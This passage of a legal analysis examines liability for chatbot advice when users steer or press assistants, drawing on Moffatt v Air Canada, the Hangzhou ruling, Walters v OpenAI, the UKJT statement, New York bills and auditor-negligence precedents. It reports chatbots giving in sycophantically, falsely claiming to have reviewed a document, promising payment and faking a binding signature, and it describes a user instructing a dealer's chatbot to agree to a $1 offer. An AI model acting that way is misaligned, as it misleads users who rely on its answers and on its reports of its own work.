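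The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in a comment also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regretted that the tribunal's reasons do not explain how the airline was careless. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Sookman later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the airline had not built the chatbot with AI at all. If so, someone may have written the wrong sentence in advance, and the case belongs with much older ones such as State Farm v Bockhorst (1972), in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

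More important for steering, Rivers never had to consider whether a customer's own wording could change whose statement the chatbot's reply was, because nobody alleged that Moffatt had steered the chatbot toward its answer. Moffatt gave the tribunal a screenshot of the reply, and the decision quotes that reply but not the question. The finding that customers need not cross-check also concerned a contradiction between two parts of the airline's own website. Nobody suggested that Moffatt had caused that contradiction, and a customer who had caused one would be much harder to excuse than a customer who missed it.

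### A German medical practice

A German appeal court has since rejected the same defence in a case that DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes. A consumer organisation sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, under the German Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The chatbot on the company's website had allegedly told people that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine, or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was untrue.

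The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the two doctors, as managing directors, responsible for the chatbot's claims, whatever data had gone into it. It refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and prohibited the false claims. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

The decision supports the tenant on attribution but on little else. A claimant who seeks an injunction under the Act does not have to prove carelessness, reliance or loss. A German user who wanted damages for bad advice would have to overcome section 675(2) of the German Civil Code, under which a person who gives advice is not liable for harm caused by following it unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. German courts often avoid this rule by finding an implied contract for advice, typically where the adviser had expertise and knew how much depended on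 the answer. It is an open question whether they would find such a contract when a visitor gets advice from a website's chatbot.

DLA Piper says the German and Canadian cases may show a trend toward holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from two decisions, one from a small-claims tribunal that found negligence and the other about an injunction. The narrower claim that a company cannot deny responsibility for its own website's chatbot is well supported.

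### The promise in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in eastern China dismissed a claim by a user who had argued with a chatbot about its false answer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used the chatbot to look up a university for a sibling who was applying. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, while the news outlet Sixth Tone reports that it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated its answer, told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service reports that it acknowledged the mistake only when Liang produced official admissions documents. Liang then sued the company that had developed and ran the chatbot in that court for 9,999 yuan.

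Liang argued that the false information had misled him and that the application had promised to pay. The AI could not bind itself by that promise because it has no legal personality under Chinese civil law. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the promise did not count as the company's either.

On the false information, the court treated the application's output as a service rather than a product. CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* reports that the user therefore had to prove fault and actual damage. According to the lawyers Song and Wang, the court found no fault because the company had used technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate and had reminded users that answers might be wrong. Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither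 side appealed, and the judgment is final.

Liang's assistant was wrong and held to its answer when challenged, whereas the assistant in variant C is right and gives way when the tenant presses it. Both behaviours show that a system's confidence after an argument is poor evidence that it is correct. The court's test for fault could also help a later claimant. If following common industry practice shows reasonable care, a provider that skips a common precaution is more open to a finding of fault. Several leading developers now test for sycophancy before release, so a company that did not might struggle to show reasonable care.

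### What the UKJT thinks an English court would do

Enyo Law notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. The UKJT's legal statement of July 2026 is the fullest attempt to predict the answer. The UKJT is an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, and it consulted on a draft before publishing the statement.

The document does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the UKJT warns readers not to rely on it for any particular circumstances. But judges have taken the UKJT's earlier work seriously. Weeks after the UKJT concluded in 2019 that cryptoassets could be property, a High Court judge adopted its analysis in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a bitcoin ransom.

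According to the UKJT, a person can be liable for negligent misstatement only if they made the false statement, someone or something made it on their behalf, or they adopted it. Slaughter and May says a business may be liable for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or represents, expressly or by implication, that the statements are true. By putting a chatbot on its website, a business may represent that it has authorised what visitors find there, and a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. A person who merely passes on text, identifies it as AI output and has no knowledge or belief about it is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

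An English court following this approach would probably decide the attribution point in *Moffatt* as Rivers did. It might be slower to find negligence, because Rivers identified no careless decision in design, testing or deployment, where the UKJT would look for a breach. In the tenant's case, that decision might be using a training signal that rewarded agreement, not running a test, or switching off extended reasoning to save money.

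The commentaries do not discuss what happens when the business that deploys the assistant makes the statement but the developer made the careless decision. In the UKJT's view, the developer usually makes no statement to users. A property website that chose a reputable model, tested it on leases and monitored complaints may have taken reasonable care. The developer may have been careless about sycophancy, but the tenant cannot easily treat the model's answer as the developer's statement. She could then lose against both, even though someone in the chain was at fault.

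English law already closes this gap for some claimants. A hospital trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, and under the UKJT's analysis it would be liable for a defective AI tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. A landlord-and-tenant website owes no such duty, but if its contract with the tenant promised accuracy, the tenant would not need to prove carelessness.

The UKJT also considers deceit, which requires that someone knew a statement was false, or was reckless about its truth, and intended another person to act on it. Training a model on user approval would rarely meet that test, but it might be met if someone instructed an assistant to tell every tenant that her position is strong in order to sell her a moving service.

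### A general assistant has no settled duty

If the tenant asked a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the UKJT's tests help her much less. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that the developer of a foundation model or a particular application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users, and that the focus should be on the company using the chatbot, for example for customer service. The developer of a general assistant offers it directly to the public, with no such company in between, so if the developer makes no statement to the tenant, nobody does.

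A provider would say that this is the right result because its service is closer to a library than to an adviser, it labels the output as AI-generated, and it does not know what any of its millions of users will do with an answer. English judges are reluctant to impose a duty toward an unlimited class of people, and the California court in the gas leak case had a similar worry about where to draw the line.

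The tenant can reply that the assistant, unlike a library, read her lease and told her that she could hand back the keys. It answered her alone, after she had explained why she wanted to know, and the company chose to build a product that does this. In Lord Reid's terms, the company could have designed the assistant to stay silent on such questions or to qualify its answer, and it did neither. If the company objects that it never knew about her, she can say it knew that people ask about leases.

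She might also point to the company's later conduct. The UKJT thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has actively issued updates to deal with risks of harm. It cites Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that software developers who actively updated cryptocurrency code owed duties to the currency's owners. On that reasoning, OpenAI's withdrawal of the over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 could be evidence that it had taken on responsibility for sycophancy. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to punish companies for fixing problems. But it adds that a company that withheld a fix would run greater risks, because it might breach a duty that existed anyway and more people would suffer losses.

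Wong considers the question entirely open and doubts that individuals will find it worthwhile to sue. In June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no US decision on a company's liability for misinformation from a chatbot on its own website, let alone from a general assistant. The user lost in the Hangzhou ruling, the closest precedent for a general assistant.

### Is a steered statement still the provider's statement?

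None of these decisions or commentaries settles what happens when the user helped to produce the answer. A provider will want to argue that the tenant led the assistant to its answer. That argument usually fails when the assistant is on a business's own website, because the business had already told its customers that the assistant spoke for it. In variant B, the tenant's hope for a yes may have changed the answer, but the business was still giving it. Similarly, an estate agent who shades an opinion to please a hopeful client is still giving the agency's opinion.

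Some users effectively write the chatbot's answer themselves. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer proposed and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a new SUV, and it agreed. Nobody in his position could have believed that the dealer had agreed. Agency law applies similar reasoning to human staff. In Armagas v Mundogas (1986), a shipping company's manager falsely told a buyer that his superiors had approved a deal. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because the buyer knew that the manager had no general authority for such deals, and an agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it. The chatbot's offer to pay Liang 100,000 yuan would probably not be binding in England for a similar reason.

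A workable way to distinguish the estate agent from the $1 car is to ask whether a reasonable person who knew what the user knew would still have taken the answer as the business's own view. Variant B falls on the tenant's side, and variant C probably does too. Both of the assistant's answers came from the same authorised source, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often regard an agreeable AI as objective. The tenant's insistence matters a great deal to a separate element of the tort, which is whether she was entitled to trust the second answer. Treating the two questions separately prevents a provider from using the user's carelessness to disclaim its product altogether.

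Variant E differs because the tenant asked for an argument for her side. Providing one is not a representation that the argument is right, any more than a barrister's speech is. If the assistant only argued her side, no one made her a false statement. If it ended by telling her without qualification that she could leave, it went beyond her request, and the ordinary analysis applies to that statement.

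In variant D the provider may be able to deny that the statement was false. "You may end the lease on the break date if you have paid everything due" is correct even if the user left out her arrears, but "You may end the lease" alone is at best incomplete. Rivers's version of the tort covers inaccurate or misleading statements, and a court could well find an answer misleading if it omits the decisive condition. The user's omission would then be relevant to fault and reliance, but the statement would still be the provider's.

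California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Losing the autonomy defense gives providers more reason to blame the user.

The tenant may do better to rely on a statement that her wording could not have influenced. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks that even a provider that labels its output and disclaims any review of it may make implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool, or how accurate the tool is. Suppose the website's operator had advertised "an impartial second opinion on your lease", knowing that its assistant tended to side with whoever was asking. A person wrote that claim, every visitor saw the same wording, and the tenant read it before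 she said what answer she hoped for.

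## When is it reasonable to rely on an answer one pushed for?

Even if a court treats the wrong answer about the lease as the provider's own statement, the tenant recovers nothing unless she relied on it and was entitled to do so. It is a question of fact whether she believed the answer and handed back the keys because of it. To decide whether she was entitled to rely on it, the court must judge what a person in her position should have done, and her steering of the system counts against her most directly in that judgment.

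### How much checking the law expects

Victims of fraud face the least demanding test of reliance. In Field v. Mans (1995), a bankruptcy case about fraud, the US Supreme Court held that a victim's reliance need only be justifiable, which depends on what the particular victim knew and could understand. Justice Souter borrowed two illustrations from the Restatement (Second) of Torts. If a seller says that land carries no mortgage, the buyer may believe it without checking the land records, even if they are in an office across the street. But if a seller says that a horse is sound, a buyer who has looked at the horse cannot complain afterwards that it has only one eye. Under section 541 of the Restatement, nobody can justifiably rely on a statement that they know is false or whose falsity is obvious to them.

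A claimant must meet a stricter standard for carelessness than for deceit. The American rule on negligent misstatement also uses the word "justifiably", but section 552A bars recovery by recipients who were negligent in relying on the misstatement. The Institute's commentary holds them to the standard of a reasonable person, even if their own judgment is poorer. An unusually trusting tenant would therefore have a stronger claim against a company that lied to her than against one that trained its assistant badly.

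English law is similarly split. In Redgrave v Hurd (1881), a solicitor told Hurd, a prospective partner, that the practice earned £300 to £400 a year. He offered papers that would have shown about £200, but Hurd did not read them. Hurd later discovered the truth, and the Court of Appeal let him out of the contract. Sir George Jessel held that a person drawn into a contract by a false statement keeps his remedy even if he could have found out the truth.

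In Steel v NRAM (2018), a borrower's solicitor emailed the lender, wrongly stating that the borrower was repaying the whole loan, and asked it to release its security. The lender had agreed to release only part of the security, but it signed the release without checking its file and lost about £370,000 when the borrower became insolvent. The UK Supreme Court found for the solicitor because a prudent lender would have checked, and she had no reason to expect this one not to.

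The tenant's claim over the lease is closer to Steel, since she wants damages for a careless statement rather than release from a contract. Her own knowledge therefore matters. She has the lease and knows about the arrears, much as the lender had the file. But the lender had negotiated the terms that the email got wrong, whereas the tenant asked the assistant because she did not trust her own reading of the clause. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the UKJT's draft statement made chatbot claims depend on whether a person had assumed responsibility and whether reliance was reasonable in context. After Steel these questions overlap, because a provider hardly assumes responsibility for reliance it could not reasonably expect.

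### When a careful user would check

Under Judge Learned Hand's formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a lawyer would read the tenant's lease for $500. With $100,000 at risk, the fee is worth paying if the chance that the assistant is wrong exceeds one in 200. Few people could be confident that the chance of error in a quick answer about a lease is lower than that. If she had asked when the council collects the shop's rubbish, a mistake would have meant one missed collection, and nobody would expect her to check. Judges do not calculate reliance this way, but the formula shows why it can be reasonable to rely on the same chatbot for one question and not for another.

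Skipping a check is harder to excuse when the check takes almost no effort. The tenant could have emailed the landlord's agent to ask what she owed. Asking the assistant whether it was sure would have been a weak check, because the same system produces both answers and, in the experiments described earlier, the question alone sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor working for a building society overlooked an unsupported chimney in a modest house, and the chimney later fell through the roof. The report had told the buyer to get her own survey, but the House of Lords ruled in her favour. Most buyers of cheap houses relied on the society's surveyor, as the surveyors knew, and paying for a second survey would have been a real burden. Lord Griffiths left open a different result for expensive houses and commercial property, where it may be reasonable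 to expect buyers to pay for their own advice. A shopkeeper with $100,000 at stake on a commercial lease is closer to those buyers.

A court expects more of a user with expertise. Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), an opinion article by two Singapore lawyers, describes a High Court decision that sanctioned a lawyer for filing citations invented by an AI tool. The court called the failure to verify them "improper, unreasonable and negligent". The article presents the ruling as a warning to businesses that deploy chatbots, but the person at fault was a user, so a provider could also cite it against a professional who acted on an unchecked answer. The ruling is much less relevant to a shopkeeper, who could not tell whether an explanation of break clauses was sound.

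A provider's claims about its system can strengthen the user's case. According to the National Law Review, Nippon Life's complaint cites OpenAI's publicity about ChatGPT's bar-exam results as a reason why Graciela Dela Torre believed it could act as her lawyer. Nippon also treats OpenAI's October 2024 ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice as proof that the company foresaw the risk. Esso v Mardon (1976) is an English parallel involving human advice. Esso told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year. He said the figure seemed too high, but trusted the greater experience of Esso's representative. The station sold far less, and Esso was liable. The tenant's initial doubts did not make it unreasonable for him to accept a reassurance from someone who plainly knew the trade better.

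### The journalist who kept asking

Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case in Georgia, includes a detailed record of a user pressing a chatbot. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. He sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release and the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. It is one party's brief, but the ABA Journal also reports that the chatbot gave the false answer after repeated requests.

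Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then opened a new conversation, supplied only a web link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl sent the link again with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl sent the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT replied that it could and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's who had never been the foundation's treasurer.

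Riehl knew this did not match the complaint. He searched for news of the accusation and found none, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. The head of the foundation told him the story was invented. When he challenged ChatGPT, it still answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. The next day Riehl and Walters each retyped the original messages word for word, and neither got the false answer, which Riehl never published.

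Walters sued. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds that Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out:

- The output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia a statement defames someone only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about them, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have. Riehl had met the refusal, a notice that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, and repeated warnings about errors. He also did not believe the output.
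- Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Cason refused to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would amount to strict liability. She also found Walters to be a public figure on gun rights, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was, and he could not.
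- Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages.

### From defamation to reliance

The person who read the false answer in Walters lost nothing, so the case was not about reliance. But the ruling on defamatory meaning depended on much the same facts as a reliance claim would. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes Cason's conclusion that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience and warnings would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". A court judging the tenant would also ask what the system had told her about its limits, what mistakes she had seen it make, and how easily she could have checked.

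Cason gave weight to the refusal even though ChatGPT later contradicted it. A provider could use that reasoning against the tenant in variant C. The first answer was correct and identified the arrears as the obstacle, so it was a more precise warning than any disclaimer could be.

The comparison is limited because Riehl never believed the output, so Cason did not have to decide whether a user who believed it could reasonably rely on it. Riehl could also see the error by comparing the summary with the complaint, whereas comparing the answer with her lease may not tell the tenant which reading is right. Finally, Riehl did not steer ChatGPT in the sense used here. He pressed it to answer, but nothing he typed hinted at embezzlement or at Walters.

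The finding on fault is also less general than it looks, because Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) quotes Cason crediting OpenAI's "industry-leading efforts" to align ChatGPT's output with "the user's intent", which she thought reduced false output. In a case about sycophancy, a claimant would argue that the system followed the user's wishes too closely. A reward signal that favours agreement might look like care under Cason's reasoning, even if it caused the tenant's harm.

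Walters is a trial court's decision about a 2023 model and binds no other court. Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that it teaches little about when a developer would be liable. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), Nataly Tedone, an English reputation lawyer, expects that as people use chatbots for everyday and professional decisions, it will become harder to assume that users will not take the output as fact. Riehl was sceptical and had the complaint in hand, but even he looked for a way the answer could be true. According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, he testified that he had briefly suspected ChatGPT of describing some other, non-public lawsuit against Walters.

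### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. Its terms, which he had accepted in January 2023 and again on the day of the conversation, stated that output might be wrong and told users to evaluate its accuracy "as appropriate for your use case", including by having a person review it. The sign-up or log-in screen carried another warning, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

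A warning can help a provider at several points in the same lawsuit. It may show that the provider never assumed responsibility, as the heading on the bank's reference did in Hedley Byrne. It may also make the user's reliance unreasonable. Cason also treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company had taken care.

In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) argued that OpenAI's warnings showed it knew it was spreading falsehoods, which made it the "high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who passes on stories while professing not to know if they are true. Cason was not persuaded. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes the result because it encourages companies to warn and journalists to verify. Goldman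 argues that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one.

A general warning that any answer may be wrong should not be enough to make reliance unreasonable, because that would defeat most reliance claims. Such a warning applies equally to a question about rubbish collection and one about a $100,000 lease, so it doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. A company that treated all its answers as unreliable would also have trouble explaining why anyone pays for the service. A warning deserves more weight when it concerns the specific task, as the refusal to open Riehl's link did. An assistant that adds "check with the landlord that nothing is outstanding" to its answer about the lease has given the tenant a reason to doubt that answer and an easy way to check it.

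English statutes limit what a disclaimer can achieve. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that excludes liability for financial loss caused by its negligence must show that the exclusion is reasonable. Smith v Eric S Bush applied the Act to a notice meant to stop a duty of care from arising, so a provider cannot avoid the test by writing "we accept no responsibility" instead of "we are not liable". In deciding what was reasonable, the judges considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have found advice elsewhere, how hard the job was, and who could better bear or insure the loss. A shopkeeper would rely on this Act, while a consumer would use the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under the 2015 Act, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, and a trader cannot exclude its obligation to perform a service with reasonable care and skill.

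Neither Act stops a court from considering an honest warning when deciding whether the user behaved sensibly. A term that caps damages at $100 is an exclusion and has to be fair. A notice that the assistant often misreads break clauses is information, and ignoring it would count against the tenant. "You must verify all output" falls between the two because it reads as advice but shifts the whole risk to the user.

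Singapore's version of the 1977 Act raises the same issues. The lawyers writing in *Business Times* doubt that a standard clause disclaiming AI errors would be reasonable there, and recommend that chatbots link to the policies they describe. A link is a good precaution, but Air Canada was still liable in *Moffatt* even though its chatbot had provided one.

### New York's attempt to limit notices

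New York's legislature has considered going further. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill 7263 in April 2025 to stop chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals, including lawyers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the bill's earlier version would have let people sue for their actual losses, and a business could not have avoided liability by disclosing that its chatbot was not human.

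The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), keeps the rule on notices, under which operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI but are not excused by doing so. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. A limited exception for steering protects an operator from liability if the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing" its terms or safeguards. A user who tricked the assistant into posing as her lawyer would fall within that exception. The tenant in variant C probably would not, because insisting on a different answer does not show that she meant to get around anything. An operator whose terms forbid tailored legal advice might argue otherwise, but that argument would fail if she had never read the terms.

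A wider bill from the same senator, S5668, would matter more to her. Under *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative, or as its agent for giving advice, could not disclaim liability for materially misleading information that causes a user financial loss. The business would avoid liability if, within 30 days of notice, it corrected the information and substantially or completely remedied the harm. The bill would not cover the developer that licensed the technology to the business, and it has no exception for users who steer the chatbot toward an answer.

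Neither has become law. S7263 was amended on 26 May 2026 and returned to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). On 5 August Gonzalez introduced a new bill with the same title, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which also went to the Rules Committee. S5668 has been in committee since 7 January, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025). City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) reports that the legislature passed other AI bills in June, including limits on chatbots for children. Any of Gonzalez's bills not passed by the end of 2026 lapses with the legislative term.

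### The designer who asked for the truth

A lawsuit may test whether a chatbot's manner can justify reliance. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes Craddock v. OpenAI OpCo, filed in federal court in the Northern District of California on 7 July 2026. The plaintiff, who owns a bridal design business, alleges that she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025, used it to draft confidentiality agreements and sent them to manufacturers. She says the agreements protected her less than ChatGPT had led her to believe.

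She also describes a conversation in July 2025 that ran from midnight to 5 a.m. She questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness, asked it to give only accurate information from then on, and had it "sign" contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It allegedly supplied an electronic signature and told her the signature was binding under a federal statute. She is suing for negligent and intentional misrepresentation, breach of that contract and violations of consumer law, and alleges that OpenAI failed to warn customers that the advice was unreliable. She argues that OpenAI induced consumers to trust ChatGPT by setting it up to communicate "authoritatively in the first person", which gave it the appearance of human authority.

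Evidence that people often mistake agreeable answers for objective ones gives that theory some support. There is less support for an effect of style itself. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a machine-like tone was as persuasive as a warm one, though they did not compare an authoritative tone with a hesitant one.

Her night of questioning could help either side. OpenAI can argue that anyone who asks a chatbot to sign a promise to be truthful already distrusts it, so the promise gave her no further reason to rely on it. She can answer that she acted as a careful customer would, raising her doubts and receiving a reassurance, as the petrol station's tenant did with Esso. But Esso's representative had forty years in the trade, while her reassurance came from the system whose reliability was in question. The promised signature also resembles the 100,000-yuan promise that the Hangzhou court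 refused to enforce.

Robin Feldman of UC Law San Francisco told the newspaper that such cases depend on whether the AI is treated as a library or an adviser. Feldman also expects courts to ask whether the customer used the product properly and whether its warnings were sufficient.

### The five conversations

The tenant in variant A has the best case for reliance because she gives every fact and asks neutrally, but she could still lose. If the clause plainly says that the tenant must have paid all rent, a court might compare her to the buyer of the one-eyed horse. She could reply that she told the assistant about the arrears and its advice took them into account, which gave her, as a layperson, good reason to think she had misunderstood the clause. Her case is stronger if she used a property website that advertises help with leases than if she used a general assistant whose terms told her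 to check its answers.

Variant B should have the same outcome. People tell their solicitors what they are hoping for and still expect an honest answer. A user's hope makes her reliance unreasonable only if she had reason to know that mentioning it could change the answer, and a general warning does not give her that reason.

Variant C is the hardest for her. The provider will argue that she cannot treat an answer as independent when she got it by refusing the previous one. She knew that nothing had changed except her insistence. She also had two contradictory answers, so one had to be wrong. If she could not tell which, she had about an even chance of losing $100,000, and under Learned Hand's formula checking would have been worth far more than a lawyer's fee.

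She argues that the reversal itself misled her. People who give in usually sound as if they are giving in, but an assistant can withdraw a correct answer in the tone of an expert who has found a mistake. It may also make a false statement about its own work, as ChatGPT did when it told Riehl that it had reviewed a document it could not open. If the assistant tells the tenant that it has reread the clause and that arrears of under three months do not count, it has given her a reason, and she cannot tell that the reason is invented. On that account, she did more than wear the system down, because she raised an objection that, as far as she could tell, turned out to be a good one.

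Both arguments are sound, and the content of the second answer should decide between them. If the assistant only apologised and said she was right, it gave her nothing new to rely on, and with $100,000 at stake a reasonable person would have asked someone else. If it gave a specific legal explanation, her reliance becomes defensible, though not safe, because the first answer had also sounded confident. The number of times she objected matters less than what she learned from each reply. A court could also accept her reliance as reasonable but reduce her damages for carelessness.

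In variant D she had the missing fact herself, as in Steel. If the answer mentioned the condition, she could not reasonably ignore it. If it did not, the outcome depends on whether a shopkeeper would realise that arrears mattered. Uploading the lease helps her in that case, because the assistant then had the text of the condition and could have asked whether she met it.

In variant E she asked for one side of an argument, so she cannot reasonably treat the answer as a verdict. Even if it ended with an unqualified statement that she is entitled to leave, that would not help her much, because she knew what instructions had produced it. If she forwarded only that statement to her brother, a court that accepted a duty to him would judge his reliance by what he could see.

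## How does the law treat people who steer human advisers?

Clients influenced their advisers long before chatbots existed. A company can assure its auditor that a dishonest employee is trustworthy, and a taxpayer can keep an awkward fact from the person preparing her return. In some cases, the client sues the adviser, who responds that the client caused the bad advice. In others, the state tries to punish the client, who argues that an adviser approved the conduct. The tenant's claim is of the first kind, but the second kind has produced clearer rules about what a client must tell an adviser.

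### Careless clients and careless auditors

Between about 1925 and 1934 a cashier named Wallach stole $329,300 from the New York stockbrokers Halle & Stieglitz. When auditors were due, he hid the shortage by moving cheques between the firm's bank accounts, so that the same money appeared in two accounts for a day. Three accounting firms examined the books and none noticed. The insurer that covered the brokers against theft by staff paid the loss and sued the accountants in the brokers' place. Two of the firms replied that the brokers had been careless too, which in New York at that time could defeat a negligence claim completely.

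In *National Surety Corp v Lybrand* (1939), an appeal court ruled by three votes to two that a jury should hear a claim against accountants over a cashier's thefts from a brokerage. The court held that a client's carelessness protects accountants only if it helped cause their failure to do the job and "report the truth". It reasoned that brokers hire accountants partly to catch thefts that the brokers' own carelessness makes possible, so slack supervision of the cashier did not protect the accountants. The judges distinguished *Craig v. Anyon* (1925), in which another broker lost more than $1.25 million to an employee and recovered only the accountants' fees. They read that case as one in which the broker had carelessly presented the embezzler to the accountants as trustworthy.

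In Shapiro v. Glekel (1974), the federal judge Cannella adopted the same test, drawing on a 1959 article by the law professor Carl Hawkins. Hawkins thought that clients may assume their adviser is doing the job properly, and are at fault only when their conduct goes "beyond passive reliance" and impairs the adviser's work.

On this approach, the tenant's failure to pay her rent is like the brokers' poor supervision, because it is the problem she brought to the adviser. Her failure to get a second opinion is passive reliance. Steering is different because it influences the assessment itself, as the broker's recommendation of the embezzler did.

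Under the audit interference rule, a client's negligence counts against it only if it interfered with the accountant's work. Most American courts that have considered the rule since they stopped denying all damages to negligent plaintiffs have rejected it. In *Scioto Mem. Hosp. Assn., Inc. v. Price Waterhouse* (1996), a hospital association blamed its accountants for encouraging it to build a retirement home that failed. The Ohio Supreme Court held that any negligence by a client can reduce its damages, whether or not it interfered with the accountant's work. Judges had created the interference rule to soften the complete bar on damages, which Ohio no longer applied. One judge, Cook, would have kept the interference rule.

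Illinois, Oklahoma, Nebraska and New York kept the older test, according to Bicks and Hoff (2012) in *Defending Audit-Malpractice Cases*. Under that test, a client's negligence is a defense only if it interfered with the accountant's work. The Illinois Supreme Court compared a badly run client to a dental patient with poor hygiene, whose neglect does not excuse a surgeon's mistake. Bicks and Hoff, who defend auditors, answer that a dentist is there to treat the patient's known condition, while a company under audit remains responsible for its own controls. New York courts still apply something like the older test. The Commercial Division Blog (2024) reports that an appeal court that year let a diner's owners sue their accountant over a manager's suspected fraud, because the accountant had not shown that their poor monitoring impeded its duty to tell them what it knew.

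A court could count the tenant's careless steering against her under either rule. An Ohio court could also count anything else careless she did, including her failure to ring the landlord, which a court using New York's limit would ignore. But courts developed that limit for accountants, and nobody has yet asked one to apply it to software.

### Clients who reassure the adviser

According to Case Judgments' summary of *Daniels v Anderson*, the Australian electronics company AWA lost $49 million through unauthorised currency trading by an employee, Andrew Koval. Its auditors, Deloitte, had failed to report serious weaknesses in its controls. AWA's board acted as a careful client should in March 1987, when it challenged the audit partner, Daniels, about surprisingly high profits. He replied, "There is nothing funny about the figures," although he had just received another report on the weaknesses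 from a junior colleague.

In Daniels v Anderson (1995), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that clients do not escape blame merely because they hired an auditor to protect them. It added that the auditor's role matters when a court divides the loss, and that in some cases the auditor should bear all of it even when the client was also at fault.

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, approved that reasoning in *Astley v Austrust Limited* (1999), a case about an overconfident client. A trustee company wanted to take over a trust that was setting up a piggery. It asked its solicitor, Astley, to look over the documents and assured him that the venture was commercially viable and carried no financial risk. A cursory look at the accounts would have shown that the trust was insolvent. Astley overlooked the danger that the trustee would be personally liable for the trust's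 debts, and the company lost more than a million dollars.

The judges found both sides at fault. The trustee's belief that it was safe did not help it, because the standard is what a reasonable person in its position would have done. Its sincerity was therefore no answer, and neither was the fact that Astley's job was to protect it from this very loss. The judges compared it to a person who hires a guard and then leaves valuables lying about. (The trustee still recovered in full, because it had also sued for breach of contract and the state's law at the time reduced only damages in tort.)

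Courts still apply this approach to unsophisticated clients, but less strictly. The NSW Court of Appeal (2018) held that even an investor as inexperienced in finance as Dr Bear should have questioned placing large sums with one man's company, but it put far more of the blame on the auditor.

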